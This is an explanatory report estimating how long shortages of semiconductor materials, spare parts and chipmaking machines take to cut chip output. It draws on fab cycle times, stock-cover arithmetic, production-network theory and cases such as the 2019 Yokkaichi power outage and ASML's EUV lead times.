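# How long semiconductor supply disruptions take to reduce chip output, by type of input

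## How chips are made and what the factories use up

A semiconductor supply disruption interrupts the flow of machines, parts or materials to fabs, the factories that make computer chips. Fabs build circuits on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and later cut each wafer into chips. Recent disruptions include Japan's 2019 controls on exports of chip materials to South Korea, controls by the United States and its allies on exports of chipmaking machines to China, and the helium shortage of 2026.

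Output rarely falls on the day a supply stops. The delay depends on how the fab uses the input and how much of it the fab already has. A fab with a month's supply of acid can keep running for a month. If it cannot buy another lithography machine, it can still use the ones it owns, which may run for decades.

### One wafer, layer by layer

Production begins with a wafer start, when a blank wafer enters the line. A fab's activity is usually measured in wafer starts per month. The wafer travels in a closed carrier with up to 24 others, and the carrier makes roughly the same round of machines for each layer of the circuit. *Flow Shop Scheduling with Stochastic Reentry* (2026), a mathematical study of such production lines, describes dozens of layers, each requiring a pass through the whole line. The same machine may therefore be handling one wafer's fifth layer and another's fiftieth at any moment,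 and a material that runs out will strand wafers at every stage of completion.

A round usually starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of insulator or metal on the wafer. Some deposition machines let gases such as silane react on the wafer's hot surface. Others knock atoms off a solid metal target and onto the wafer. Copper wiring is grown in a plating bath. A few firms dominate each type of machine. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, used data from about 2021 to put the combined share of the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research at 91% for plasma deposition tools, one major type.

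Lithography then prints the pattern. A machine called a track coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and a scanner projects the pattern onto the coating from a master plate called a mask. The light changes the photoresist so that a developer can wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts. Two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the advanced tracks in Lin's data. Scanners use either deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, from a laser whose gas is mostly neon, or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints finer lines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV scanners.

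The fab then etches the wafer by exposing it to a plasma, usually of gases that contain fluorine or chlorine, which eats away the film wherever the resist has left it bare. Helium flows behind the wafer to carry off the heat. For some layers, an ion implanter also shoots atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the silicon to change how it conducts. The fab cleans the wafer with acids, solvents and very pure water between these steps. Where the next layer needs a flat surface, a polishing machine presses the wafer against a rotating pad covered in slurry, a liquid full of fine abrasive particles. The fab then repeats the sequence, starting with a new film.

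| Step | Machines | Parts that wear out | Materials used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Vapor deposition chambers, furnaces, plating tools | Heaters, chamber liners, quartz tubes | Silane and other gases, metal targets, plating solution |
| Lithography | Tracks, DUV and EUV scanners | Laser and light-source modules, optics | Photoresist, developer, solvents, neon |
| Etching | Plasma etchers | Silicon and quartz rings, pump parts | Fluorine and chlorine gases, helium |
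| Doping | Ion implanters | Ion sources, filaments | Arsine, phosphine, boron trifluoride |
| Cleaning | Wet benches, single-wafer cleaners | Pumps, valves, seals | Sulfuric and hydrofluoric acid, hydrogen peroxide, pure water |
| Polishing | Polishing machines | Wafer-holding rings and membranes | Slurry, pads, conditioning disks |
| Packaging and test | Saws, bonders, testers | Probe cards, test sockets | Substrates, solder, resin |

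### How long it takes

Cycle time is how long a wafer takes to go through fabrication. *Understanding Lead Times*, an undated guide from ECIA, a trade body for the electronic components industry, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, which includes all the work from one lithography step to the next. Process generations are named in nanometers, and newer ones have smaller numbers and more layers. A 28-nanometer chip may have 40 to 50 layers and a 7-nanometer chip 80 to 85, so ECIA estimates cycle times of roughly 40 days and 80 to 85 days. These estimates assume one day per layer; at 1.5 days, the 7-nanometer wafer would take about four months.

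ECIA's figure for 5-nanometer chips is 100 days, but only for a fab without EUV. Actual 5- and 3-nanometer lines use EUV and need fewer layers, because one EUV exposure can replace several DUV ones. Three to four months seems a fair working figure for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). It fits the schedule that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC gave for its 3-nanometer process. In remarks quoted by the research firm SemiAnalysis, chief executive C. C. Wei told investors that mass production would begin in the second half of 2022, but that the revenue would come in the first quarter of 2023 because of the long cycle time.

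Processing takes up less than half of that time. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) found that, in one fab's records, processing took up 20.2% of the average cycle time and waiting in racks and queues took up 28.8%. The average cycle time was only 23.4 days, so this was clearly not a leading-edge line, and individual lots took from about 10 to about 46 days. ECIA names waiting between steps as the biggest influence on cycle time. A fab that starts fewer wafers should have shorter queues, so the wafers already inside will probably come out somewhat sooner than the normal cycle time suggests.

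The wafers on a fab's line are part of its work in progress, which also includes chips still in packaging or test. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a week and takes 15 weeks to process each one has about 150,000 on the line.

After fabrication, machines test the chips on the wafer, cut the wafer into dies (the bare chips), mount each die in a package that connects it to external circuits, and test it again. ECIA allows four to eight weeks for final assembly and test. AI chips take longer. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the supply of AI chip components, gives one to four weeks for wafer testing and cutting, then about eight weeks for packaging, assembly and final test. Adding three to four months for fabrication brings the total to roughly five to seven months.

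An AI accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs large AI models, is several chips in one unit. Its processor consists of one or more logic dies, which in current models come from 3- to 5-nanometer lines, mostly TSMC's. Its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are made in separate memory fabs by companies such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the two. In CoWoS, TSMC's main version for AI chips, the dies and memory stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that carries signals between them, and this assembly then goes onto a larger substrate. The HBM has to be on hand before the joining starts, so a disruption at a memory fab can hold up an accelerator whose processor is already finished.

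### Three classes of input and where the stock sits

Fabs rely on three classes of input, which they use up at very different speeds. Machines are durable, so losing access to new ones doesn't affect those already installed. A writer at EmbeddedRelated points out that fabs making older types of chip run profitably on equipment whose cost their owners wrote off years ago. Fabs need spare parts and servicing intermittently, when a component wears out or maintenance falls due. According to the logistics firm Kuehne+Nagel, fabs must replace components before the end of their working life, many parts fit only one model of machine, and a supplier without stock can take days or weeks to make one. Fabs need a continuous supply of consumables, the materials used up in production.

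The types of input overlap a little. TSMC sorts its major raw materials into blank wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and a group it calls "slurry, pad, disk". Polishing pads and disks are solid objects that wear out, much like spare parts, but a fab uses them up so steadily that they are effectively consumables.

For a consumable, the figure to look for is weeks of cover, which is usable stock divided by normal weekly consumption. A fab that holds 1,200 bottles of photoresist and uses 200 a week has six weeks of cover. If 300 of those bottles will expire before the fab can use them, it has four and a half weeks.

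A fab's stock is hard to count because the fab holds only some of it. Suppliers keep more in nearby warehouses and often own it until the factory takes it. The logistics firm Dimerco has run such a warehouse in Beijing since 2008 for chip testing and packaging plants, which pay according to what they use. More stock is on ships and trucks, and suppliers hold raw materials that let them keep producing for a while after their own deliveries stop. A figure of three months of stock may or may not include goods at sea.

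Who owns the stock may also matter. A supplier's local warehouse is as useful as the fab's own store after a fire at a distant chemical plant, but it may be useless if a government order forbids the supplier to deliver.

TSMC has been shortening these supply chains. It reports that most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations closer to its main fabs, and that most of its gas suppliers have plants in several regions. Outsiders cannot easily check how much this reduces the risk of disruption, because TSMC identifies its suppliers only by letter, from "A Company" to "Y Company".

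Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods. If a fab can get a replacement before its weeks of cover run out, the disruption does not affect production. Lead times move with demand. In September 2025, the industry association SEMI (2025) presented a survey showing that inventories were back at normal levels across the supply chain while lead times were rising again.

### Running around the clock, and changing materials slowly

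Fabs run 24 hours a day, all year, mainly because their costs hardly fall when they stop. An EUV scanner cost about $150 million at the time of Lin's article, and it loses value whether or not it is printing. Fabs also avoid stopping because furnaces and vacuum chambers drift out of adjustment when they cool or stand idle, and a wafer that waits too long between certain steps can oxidize or pick up contamination.

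A busy fab therefore has no spare night shift in which to catch up. During the shortage that followed the pandemic, Yinug wrote in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* that output does not rise by "flipping a switch". A new fab takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) by SIA, the American chipmakers' association, so in the short term the only remedy is to use existing fabs more fully. A fab whose machines already run all the time cannot make up most of a lost week's production.

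Another fab can't easily take over the work, either. OECD's *The chip landscape* counts 1,326 fabs in production worldwide, including research and pilot lines, but few can substitute for one another. The OECD notes that a 40-nanometer process tuned for radio chips is of little use to a company that needs a second source for a power-management chip designed for a different 40-nanometer process.

The same sensitivity makes changing a material slow. Fabs test any new material, supplier or machine before using it in production, a procedure called qualification. Engineers analyze samples for impurities, run trial wafers, and compare the finished chips with those made the old way. A trace of metal in an acid may cause no visible harm at the cleaning step but still ruin transistors that engineers can't test until weeks later. So if qualification requires finished chips, it takes at least one cycle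 time, and one failed attempt may double that.

A change also affects many products at once. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) reports that products of the same technology share around 90% of their process steps, and TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. In *From prototype to global fab scale*, Panasonic Industry, which sells components for chipmaking machines, advertises up to about 12 months' notice of changes to its parts so that customers can plan the testing.

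### What it means for output to fall

"Output falls" can mean fewer wafer starts, fewer finished chips, or fewer chips than the industry would otherwise have made. A disruption may cause any one of these without the others, and forecasts are hard to compare when it is unclear which meaning applies.

Counting wafer starts is the easiest way to measure output, but it doesn't account for yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A fab that switches to a lower-quality photoresist may start as many wafers as before and still produce fewer working chips.

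How soon a shortage reduces chip output depends on where the missing input enters the line. If blank wafers stop arriving, wafer starts drop as soon as the stock is gone, but the fab keeps finishing wafers already on the line for a full cycle time. If photoresist runs out, completed wafers stop coming within days, because the fab needs it for nearly every layer and even wafers two layers from completion get stuck. A packaging shortage need not reduce wafer starts at all. When Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had ordered wafers well before it could use them and that they would wait in TSMC's die bank, a store of finished but uncut wafers, until there was capacity to package them. Packaging plants can also draw on a die bank for a time when fabrication stops.

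A cut in new machines usually leaves chip output lower than it would otherwise have been. SEMI put the world's capacity for advanced processes at 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 and forecast 1.16 million for 2026. If deliveries of new machines had stopped and capacity had stayed at the 2025 level, it would have been about 15% below the forecast, even though no fab would have started fewer wafers than the year before and no customer would have received fewer chips. Production statistics do not record this kind of loss, and any estimate of its size depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

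## Calculating the delay between a supply cut and lost output

Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of when a supply cut will start to reduce output. For a consumable, the estimate depends on the fab's stock, the share of normal supply that has stopped, and the time it takes to finish a wafer after the last step that uses the material. For machines, it depends on how fast capacity was growing, how many new machines are waiting to be installed, and how quickly old ones are retired. The worked examples below use round, assumed values.

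### How long a stock lasts

A fab's stock of a material at the end of a week is its stock at the start, plus deliveries, minus use. *A differentiable model of supply-chain shocks* (2025), which simulates firms that supply one another, applies this rule to every input and caps each firm's production at what its inputs allow. A fab with six weeks of stock can therefore work normally for six weeks after deliveries stop. Goods in transit extend this time if they are already past the obstruction and are not counted in the six weeks. If shipments take three weeks, those that left before the cut will supply the fab for three weeks, and its stock will then last another six.

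Often only part of the supply stops. If a fab loses a fraction f of its supply, it makes up the difference from its stock, so a stock that would cover S weeks of normal use lasts S/f weeks. At a 15% shortfall, six weeks of stock lasts 40 weeks (6 ÷ 0.15). Output then drops to 85% of normal, because the fab still receives 85% of what it needs.

A larger stock delays that drop but doesn't make it smaller. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, proves that in a network of firms, capacities and trading links determine which firms eventually run short and by how much, while stocks determine when.

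A larger stock reduces the total loss from a temporary cut. If a fab loses a fraction f of its supply for D weeks, it falls f × D weeks of supply short and loses the production that its stock cannot cover. A fab with six weeks of stock would lose 1.8 weeks of production in a 15% shortfall lasting a year (0.15 × 52 − 6), and four weeks in a total cut lasting ten weeks.

These formulas depend on an accurate figure for cover, which is easy to get wrong, for example when a fab recycles some of its supply. Suppose a fab runs 1,000 units of a gas through its machines each week, recovers 600 and buys 400. With 2,400 units in store, it has six weeks of cover, because it needs to replace only 400 a week. Extending the six weeks to allow for the 60% recycling rate counts the recycling twice and gives 15 weeks, which is too long. Dividing the stock by the full 1,000 units ignores recycling and gives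 2.4 weeks, which is too short. Both cover and shortfall should be calculated from net purchases.

Stocks also run out sooner when production grows. Stock that would last six weeks at last year's rate of use lasts five if use has risen by 20%. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020) simulates the British economy during the pandemic. After 11 time steps, the information technology sector produced less in a run with normal demand than in one where demand had also collapsed, because normal demand had used up the sector's stock of electronics sooner.

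The stock also has to be usable. In February 2022, the storage company Western Digital (2022) announced that contamination of a material had disrupted both sites where it makes flash memory with its partner Kioxia. It estimated the loss at 6.5 exabytes (6.5 billion gigabytes) or more.

Calculating from average cover can also underestimate lost output, because some fabs hold less than the average. Suppose ten equal fabs have cover ranging from one week to ten, an average of 5.5 weeks. In a five-week total cut, the four with the least cover run out after one, two, three and four weeks. Together they lose ten weeks of one fab's production, a fifth of what the ten fabs would normally make in that time. If every fab had the average cover, none would lose any output. *Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies* (2024) found the same effect in a simulated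 economy, where uneven stocks spread a shock further. Firms in that model held about 25 days of inputs on average, and halving this lowered output by up to 1%, or up to 3.5% assuming that a shortage of any input cuts production.

### From an empty store to missing chips

Chips keep coming out of packaging for a while after a fab runs short of an input. This section assumes a wafer spends 12 weeks in the fab and its chips spend eight weeks in packaging and test. Leading-edge AI chips usually take longer, but *Deepbullwhip* (2026), a simulation of chip supply chains, also uses a 12-week lead time for a contract chipmaker.

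A fab needs blank wafers only at wafer start. If deliveries stop, the supply of chips falls after 26 weeks, because the stock lasts six weeks and the wafers already started then supply chips for another 20. The fab needs photoresist at every patterning step, so if those deliveries stop, the supply falls after about 14 weeks. Once the photoresist stock is gone, only the chips in packaging and test are left, and they last eight weeks.

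In general, the delay is the time that goods in transit last, plus S/f, plus the time needed to finish a chip after the last step that uses the input. The table shows the delay for a fab that has six weeks of cover, has nothing in transit, and spreads a partial shortage evenly over all its wafers.

| Shortfall | Stock lasts | Chips fall if input is needed only at wafer start | Chips fall if input is needed at every patterning step | Output falls to |
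|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 weeks | 26 weeks | 14 weeks | 0 |
| 50% | 12 weeks | 32 weeks | 20 weeks | 50% |
| 30% | 20 weeks | 40 weeks | 28 weeks | 70% |
| 15% | 40 weeks | 60 weeks | 48 weeks | 85% |

Work in progress delays both the loss of output and the recovery. Suppose deliveries of blank wafers stop for ten weeks. The fab starts no wafers from week 6 to week 10, so it finishes no chips from week 26 to week 30. For the 16 weeks in between, deliveries and wafer starts are back to normal and customers still receive every chip they ordered, so chip shipments in week 20 would give no sign of the coming loss. Sending more blank wafers once the gap arrives cannot shorten it, because they take 20 weeks to become chips.

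Queues inside the fab make these dates less certain. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis with data from a fab in Reutlingen, Germany, found that half the products spent more than 70% of their cycle time waiting for machines, and that cycle times for some products rose substantially with the amount of work in progress. When the fab starts fewer wafers, the queues shorten, so output may rise a little before it drops, and the drop may come before week 26. Starting extra wafers to catch up has the opposite effect because it lengthens the queues. The extra wafers would probably collect at a few steps. In the fab studied in *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing*, seven process steps accounted for about 55% of all cycle time.

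A fab can also choose when to lose output. Suppose photoresist deliveries stop completely and every layer uses the same amount. The 12 weeks' worth of wafers on the line have, on average, half their layers left, so finishing them all takes six weeks of normal photoresist supply, which is what the fab has in stock. If the fab immediately stopped starting new wafers, it could finish every wafer on the line and keep producing chips until week 20. If it kept starting wafers at the usual rate, it would finish only six weeks' worth and leave the rest partly processed.

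But halting starts is a bad choice if the cut is short. If photoresist came back after seven weeks, the fab that halted starts would have lost seven weeks of production, while the fab that carried on would have lost only one, provided the waiting wafers had not deteriorated. Managers have to guess how long the disruption will last, and they lose output if they guess too long or too short.

### When the missing input is a machine

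After a cut in the supply of consumables, chip output stays normal for a period and then drops suddenly, whereas a cut in machine deliveries causes a shortfall in output that starts at zero and grows.

Suppose an industry has a capacity of 100 that grows by 20% a year, close to the 18% growth that SEMI forecast for advanced processes in 2026. Deliveries of new machines then stop. For six months, fabs sustain that growth by installing machines they have already received. After that, they retire 3% of their capacity each year without replacing it. After two years, capacity is 100 × 1.2^0.5 × 0.97^1.5, or about 105, compared with 144 without the cut.

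| Years after deliveries stop | Capacity | Capacity without the cut | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 1 | 108 | 120 | 10% |
| 2 | 105 | 144 | 27% |
| 3 | 102 | 173 | 41% |
| 5 | 96 | 249 | 62% |

Two years after deliveries stop, this industry makes more chips than it did on the day of the cut, but 27% fewer than it would have made without the cut. Capacity falls back to its starting level only after about three and a half years. A government could therefore conclude that its export controls were working or that they weren't, depending on whether it compared output with the level it would have reached without the cut or with the starting level.

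The gap is 1 − ((1 − d) ÷ (1 + g))^(t − b), where g is the annual growth rate of capacity without the cut, d the annual retirement rate, t the years since deliveries stopped and b the years of growth still awaiting installation. The growth rate affects the gap most. With no retirements, the gap after two years is still 24%, but if capacity would have grown by only 10% a year, the gap is 17%.

Finished chips lag behind capacity by the same 20 weeks as before. The first chips to go missing are those the new machines would have started making after six months, so customers notice nothing for about 46 weeks. The 3% retirement rate assumes that spare parts and servicing continue. Without them, machines would go out of service faster.

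The contrast between a sudden drop and a widening gap is clearest in a single fab. Across an industry, a shortage of a consumable can also reduce output gradually. In the ten-fab example, a long total cut would close one fab a week, so industry output would fall in steps of 10%.

### What bends these curves

The formulas don't account for how buyers and suppliers react before the stock runs out. These reactions can shift the drop in output by months.

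A fab's simplest response is to use less of the material. If supply falls by 15% and the fab can save 10% without making fewer chips, it draws down its stock each week by 5% of a normal week's use instead of 15%. A six-week stock then lasts 120 weeks instead of 40. Small savings extend the stock most when the shortfall is small. If supply stops completely, the same 10% saving makes a six-week stock last less than seven weeks.

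Buyers may also order more than they need. When a supplier fills the same percentage of every order, a customer can get more by doubling its order. Sanabria analyzes this as a game and finds that inflated orders shift deliveries from one customer to another without lowering the total. Inflated orders can also spread the shortage. If a fab normally buys from two photoresist makers and one has a fire, the fab may inflate its orders to both. The undamaged supplier may then have to ration customers that never bought from the burned plant.

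Similarly, precautionary buying increases the industry's total cover only while suppliers have spare capacity. Once they are producing at their limit, one buyer can add stock only by leaving less for others. Ten fabs with 5.5 weeks of cover each would lose no output in a five-week cut. If hoarding redistributed the same stock so that their cover ranged evenly from one week to ten, they would together lose a fifth of their output over the five weeks.

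Inflated orders also make the shortfall hard to measure from outside, because an order book records what customers asked for, not what they use. Orders tend to swing more widely at each stage up the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. In *Deepbullwhip*, cutting the contract chipmaker's lead time from 12 weeks to eight reduced this amplification roughly tenfold, while removing it entirely at the distributor reduced it by only 11%. The severity of the effect differed 155-fold between real chip sales data and an artificial demand series, so planning tools tested on artificial data may be far too optimistic, according to the study.

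A new supplier can end the shortage, but only after qualification. If qualification takes Q weeks and starts on the day of the cut, the fab loses no output as long as S/f is at least Q. The largest shortfall it can withstand without losing output is therefore S/Q. A fab with six weeks of cover and a 12-week qualification could withstand a shortfall of 50%. If one failed attempt doubled the qualification time to 24 weeks, it could withstand only 25%. In a total cut, it would lose six weeks of production if qualification took 12 weeks and 18 weeks if it took 24. A fab that has already qualified a second supplier only has to wait for delivery, if that supplier has material to spare.

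Some inputs have no second supplier to qualify. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists EUV lithography, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and gallium refining among the steps with few or no ready substitutes. Akimitsu also argues that the danger is losing such an input, not paying more for it, because it makes up so little of the product's cost. A fab would pay several times the usual price for photoresist to keep its line running. Paying more helps when other industries use the same material and can do without it, but it does not increase supply if only fabs buy the material or if producers cannot make more. Helium is a partial example, since Australia exports large amounts of natural gas but lacks the equipment to capture the helium in it (*Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar*, 2026).

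Forecasts depend heavily on which inputs the forecaster treats as essential. *In and out of lockdown* (2021) modelled the British economy and gave much more pessimistic results when every input was essential to production than when only some were. A fab can run without new office furniture but not without hydrofluoric acid. Most of the other materials that touch a wafer are probably essential too, at least until engineers have qualified a replacement.

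### What production-network theory says about the loss

Economists have studied the related question of how much a shortage of one good costs the whole economy. They usually rely on Hulten's theorem, under which a small change in one industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to spending on that industry's product. The chip market is about $500 billion, so if chips became 5% harder to make, the world would lose about $25 billion.

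Elliott and Jackson (2025) argue in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* that this holds only in the long run, once prices, suppliers and workers have had time to adjust. In the short run, a carmaker that receives 5% fewer chips builds 5% fewer cars, whatever the chips cost. The products that depend on chips are worth about $5 trillion, so a 5% shortage could cost $250 billion, ten times the long-run figure.

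The method calculates how a shortage spreads down the supply chain. It assumes that suppliers cut deliveries to all their customers by the same proportion, and that nobody can switch supplier or renegotiate. Each producer then makes only as much as its scarcest input allows, which reduces supply to its own customers, and the calculation repeats until the results stop changing. If a fab received 90% of its normal photoresist and 70% of its acid, and had no stock of either, it would run at 70% of normal output. Extra photoresist would not help, and the two shortages would not add up to a 40% loss.

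The short-run loss is at most the percentage shortage multiplied by the value of all final goods that depend on the input, directly or indirectly. The loss reaches this limit when a shock hits every producer of the input and the downstream goods cannot be made without it, and is smaller otherwise.

Much of this applies to chipmaking. Fabs follow fixed recipes, qualification keeps them from switching inputs quickly, and any shock to the sole supplier of an input, such as EUV scanners, affects the whole industry. Elliott and Jackson also cite evidence from outside the chip industry that inputs are complements over a quarter, so losing one makes the others less useful, but weak substitutes over a year.

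The main thing missing from Elliott and Jackson's analysis is stockpiles, which they mention but assume firms exhaust quickly. In one of their examples, an input disappears for a quarter of a year, and users lose up to a quarter of their annual output. With six weeks of stock, they would lose seven weeks of output instead of 13, or about 13% of the year's total. In a partial shortage, stocks may last until buyers have found other suppliers, which would prevent the large short-run loss. Six weeks of stock lasts 40 weeks if supply falls 15% short.

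The theory also leaves out durable machines, since its producers use only labor and goods that are used up in production. Under its rules, losing the whole supply of an input stops production, but in the example above, losing all new machines left capacity 10% lower after a year than it would otherwise have been. The proportional rule would apply to a fab's working machines rather than to its purchases of new ones.

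The assumption of equal rationing is also weak. Elliott and Jackson describe a medium run in which prices adjust and scarce goods go to the buyers who value them most. In a chip shortage, chips would then go to cars rather than cheap toys, and the total loss could fall anywhere between the short-run and long-run figures. Export controls also ration unequally, because they cut off chosen buyers completely and may leave more for everyone else.

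Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, model closed shipping routes and allow some adjustment. Prices stay fixed, but buyers who lose a supplier turn to those they can still reach. They estimate that a sustained closure of the Strait of Hormuz would remove production worth 2.8% of world GDP, and that about four fifths of that loss would begin with producers who go short of inputs. They stress that this is not a forecast, because the estimate leaves out strategic reserves, pipelines that bypass the strait, and substitution prompted by higher prices.

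For chips, the model may also err in the other direction. It divides each economy into 50 sectors and assumes that, within a sector, one supplier's goods can replace another's. But a fab that lost its photoresist could not use paint instead, even if both came from the chemical sector. Such models are useful for ranking vulnerabilities, but they cannot predict when a particular fab will run out of a particular material.

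### A power failure, where there is almost no stock

Cheap inputs can matter a great deal. To illustrate this, Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Larry Summers, who imagined a country losing most of its electricity. He suggested that some economists would calculate that the loss must be small because electricity was only 4% of the economy. A memory fab in Japan is a real example of lost power. Backup systems can keep essential equipment running for a time, but a fab cannot store weeks of electricity as it stores acid, so S is close to zero.

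On June 15, 2019, the power failed in the Yokkaichi region, where Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) ran flash memory fabs in a joint venture with Western Digital. The outage lasted 13 minutes (Shilov, 2019). Twelve days later, Western Digital (2019) estimated that it would lose about 6 exabytes of memory, most of it in the following quarter. Shilov put this at about half of the company's quarterly supply, or six and a half weeks of production.

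The estimated loss of production time was some 5,000 times the length of the outage. If lost output were proportional to lost input, the fab would have lost only 13 minutes of production. It lost far more because the power cut damaged equipment and unfinished wafers that the fab would have kept using after the power returned. In Western Digital's *WDC Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, on July 31, executives said that the fab had scrapped work in progress and that nearly all the equipment had only just returned to normal. The relevant duration was therefore the recovery time, about six and a half weeks. It matches the estimated loss partly by coincidence. The machines came back gradually, so lost production time explains only part of the missing memory, and scrapped wafers presumably account for much of the rest.

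A material shortage would usually do less damage than a power failure, which may ruin the wafers inside machines at the time. Wafers waiting for photoresist can often continue when it arrives, although some will have waited too long.

The lost memory had less effect on sales than on production. Executives expected to avoid most of the impact on revenue, and revenue for the next quarter was $4.0 billion, at the top of their forecast range. Total revenue is an imperfect measure of the effect because the company also sells hard drives. But flash memory had been in surplus, Western Digital had been running its share of the fabs below capacity, and it had inventory to sell. Stored chips can sustain sales while a fab is stopped, just as a fab's stock of inputs can sustain production while a supplier is stopped. The direct cost was also lower than expected. In October 2019, Western Digital reported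 a further charge of $68 million for damaged inventory and idle factory costs, compared with its forecast of at least $170 million. Including the $145 million already recorded, the total was $213 million.

An explosion in October 2026 closed Intel's Fab 28 in Israel for about two weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown* reports that Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters. The assumed production times spread the lost output over a similar period. Wafers close to completion in mid-October would have become finished chips in mid-December, after eight weeks of packaging and test, and wafers due to start that week would have become finished chips in early March.

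## New manufacturing equipment

The explosion at Intel's fab stopped machines that were already running, whereas a halt in deliveries of new machines only prevents the industry from adding capacity. SEMI (2026) put sales of wafer fab equipment at $116.9 billion in 2025 and forecast $143.9 billion for 2026. Evidence on how long machines last suggests that very little of this spending goes on replacing worn-out ones. If most of it did, a halt in deliveries would soon reduce existing output as well.

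### How long the machines last

About 95% of the lithography systems that ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to the *Strategic report* in its annual report for 2025. About 1,800 systems from the PAS 5500 series, which dates from the early 1990s, were also still in use, or about 95% of the series, according to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), an article for ASML's website. They print chips for cars, medical devices and other products that don't need the finest lines.

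If the average machine sold in those 30 years is now 10 to 15 years old, a total loss of 5% means that less than half a percent of machines were retired each year. The growth example in the previous section used a 3% annual retirement rate, which looks too high for lithography, but a lower rate would barely change the results.

The 95% figure comes from a company that profits from its reputation for durable machines, and it covers only lithography. Scanners that have moved to less demanding fabs also count as in use. ASML buys back old machines and refurbishes around 30 a year for resale, so an advanced fab may part with a scanner long before it stops working. EUV machines are too new to have a similar record. ASML introduced its main EUV series in 2013, and chipmakers have used it in mass production only since about 2020.

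### From order to production

After a chipmaker orders a machine, the toolmaker must obtain parts, then build, test and ship it. Engineers must then install and qualify it. In 2026, some of the longest waits are for parts. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, September 2026) reported that the rush to build fabs had caused shortages of specialized components. The market research firm TrendForce collected other waits from the Chinese and Korean trade press in *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (August 2026). RF power supplies, which energize the plasma in etching and deposition chambers, had some of the longest waits.

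| Item | Reported lead time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scarcest machine components | Up to 40 months |
| Imported RF power supplies | Up to 24 months |
| High-end packaging and test machines | More than 18 months |
| Etching and deposition machines | 12 months, twice the earlier figure |
| Deposition machines from Piotech (China) | About 10 months |
| Etching machines from AMEC (China) | About 9 months |

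Adding these times together would overstate the wait. If a toolmaker promises an etcher in 12 months when one of the etcher's parts takes 24, it must already have that part in stock or on order. If it ran out of parts, its delivery time would jump toward that of the slowest part. The 40-month figure is also a maximum, and most parts arrive much sooner.

Rising demand caused these delays, and they vary widely. TrendForce also described a South Korean supplier whose lead times for some machines had grown from 3–4 months to 6–8 months. In April 2022, SemiMedia (2022), a trade news site, relayed a report that some key machines already took up to 18 months because lenses, valves, pumps and microcontrollers were scarce.

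The delivery time for an EUV scanner depends more on the backlog of orders than on the time needed to build one. In July 2026, ASML's finance chief said the company had sold nearly all its 2027 capacity for standard EUV machines. A customer ordering then could expect delivery in 2028 at the earliest, at least 17 months later. The queue had grown three months later, when Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly considered ordering equipment earlier. As with inflated orders for materials, ordering early improves a buyer's place in the queue but doesn't increase the number of machines.

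Building an EUV scanner is slow because its main modules come from different places. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, described the process in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview. The light source comes from San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, and the optics and wafer stage come from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the whole machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart and sends it to the customer on many planes. Engineers rebuild it in the fab and test it again. Patel said that this takes "many, many months". Simpler machines take less time. After the 2021 fire described below, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas had a replacement polishing machine in production within four weeks of delivery.

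The machine also has to be installed in a finished building. Patel said building a fab takes two to three years, somewhat longer than SIA estimated in 2022. Once the machine has passed its tests, the extra wafers still have to go through the whole production line. If a chipmaker ordered an EUV scanner in July 2026, received it in January 2028 and took six months to install and qualify it, the first additional AI accelerators would be ready around the end of 2028 or early 2029.

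Machines partway through this process can soften a supply cut caused by an accident, such as a fire at a lens factory, but not one caused by a ban on delivering them. ASML's order backlog was €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, more than its sales for the year, but an order does not help a customer barred from receiving the machine.

If deliveries stopped for a year and then resumed at the planned rate, the chipmaker would remain one year's deliveries short of its planned fleet. It could catch up only if the toolmaker had spare capacity, and ASML expects to have none in 2027 or 2028.

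### EUV machines and gigawatts of AI chips

ASML's *Financial performance*, another part of the annual report, records sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Six of those 92 machines were High-NA models, a new type whose larger optics print finer lines, and the rest were standard low-NA models. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could build around 65 low-NA machines that year. It planned to raise annual capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In October it said it was trying to exceed the 2028 figure.

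Patel estimated in March that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to build a little over 100 a year by 2030. ASML now hopes to reach that rate by 2028.

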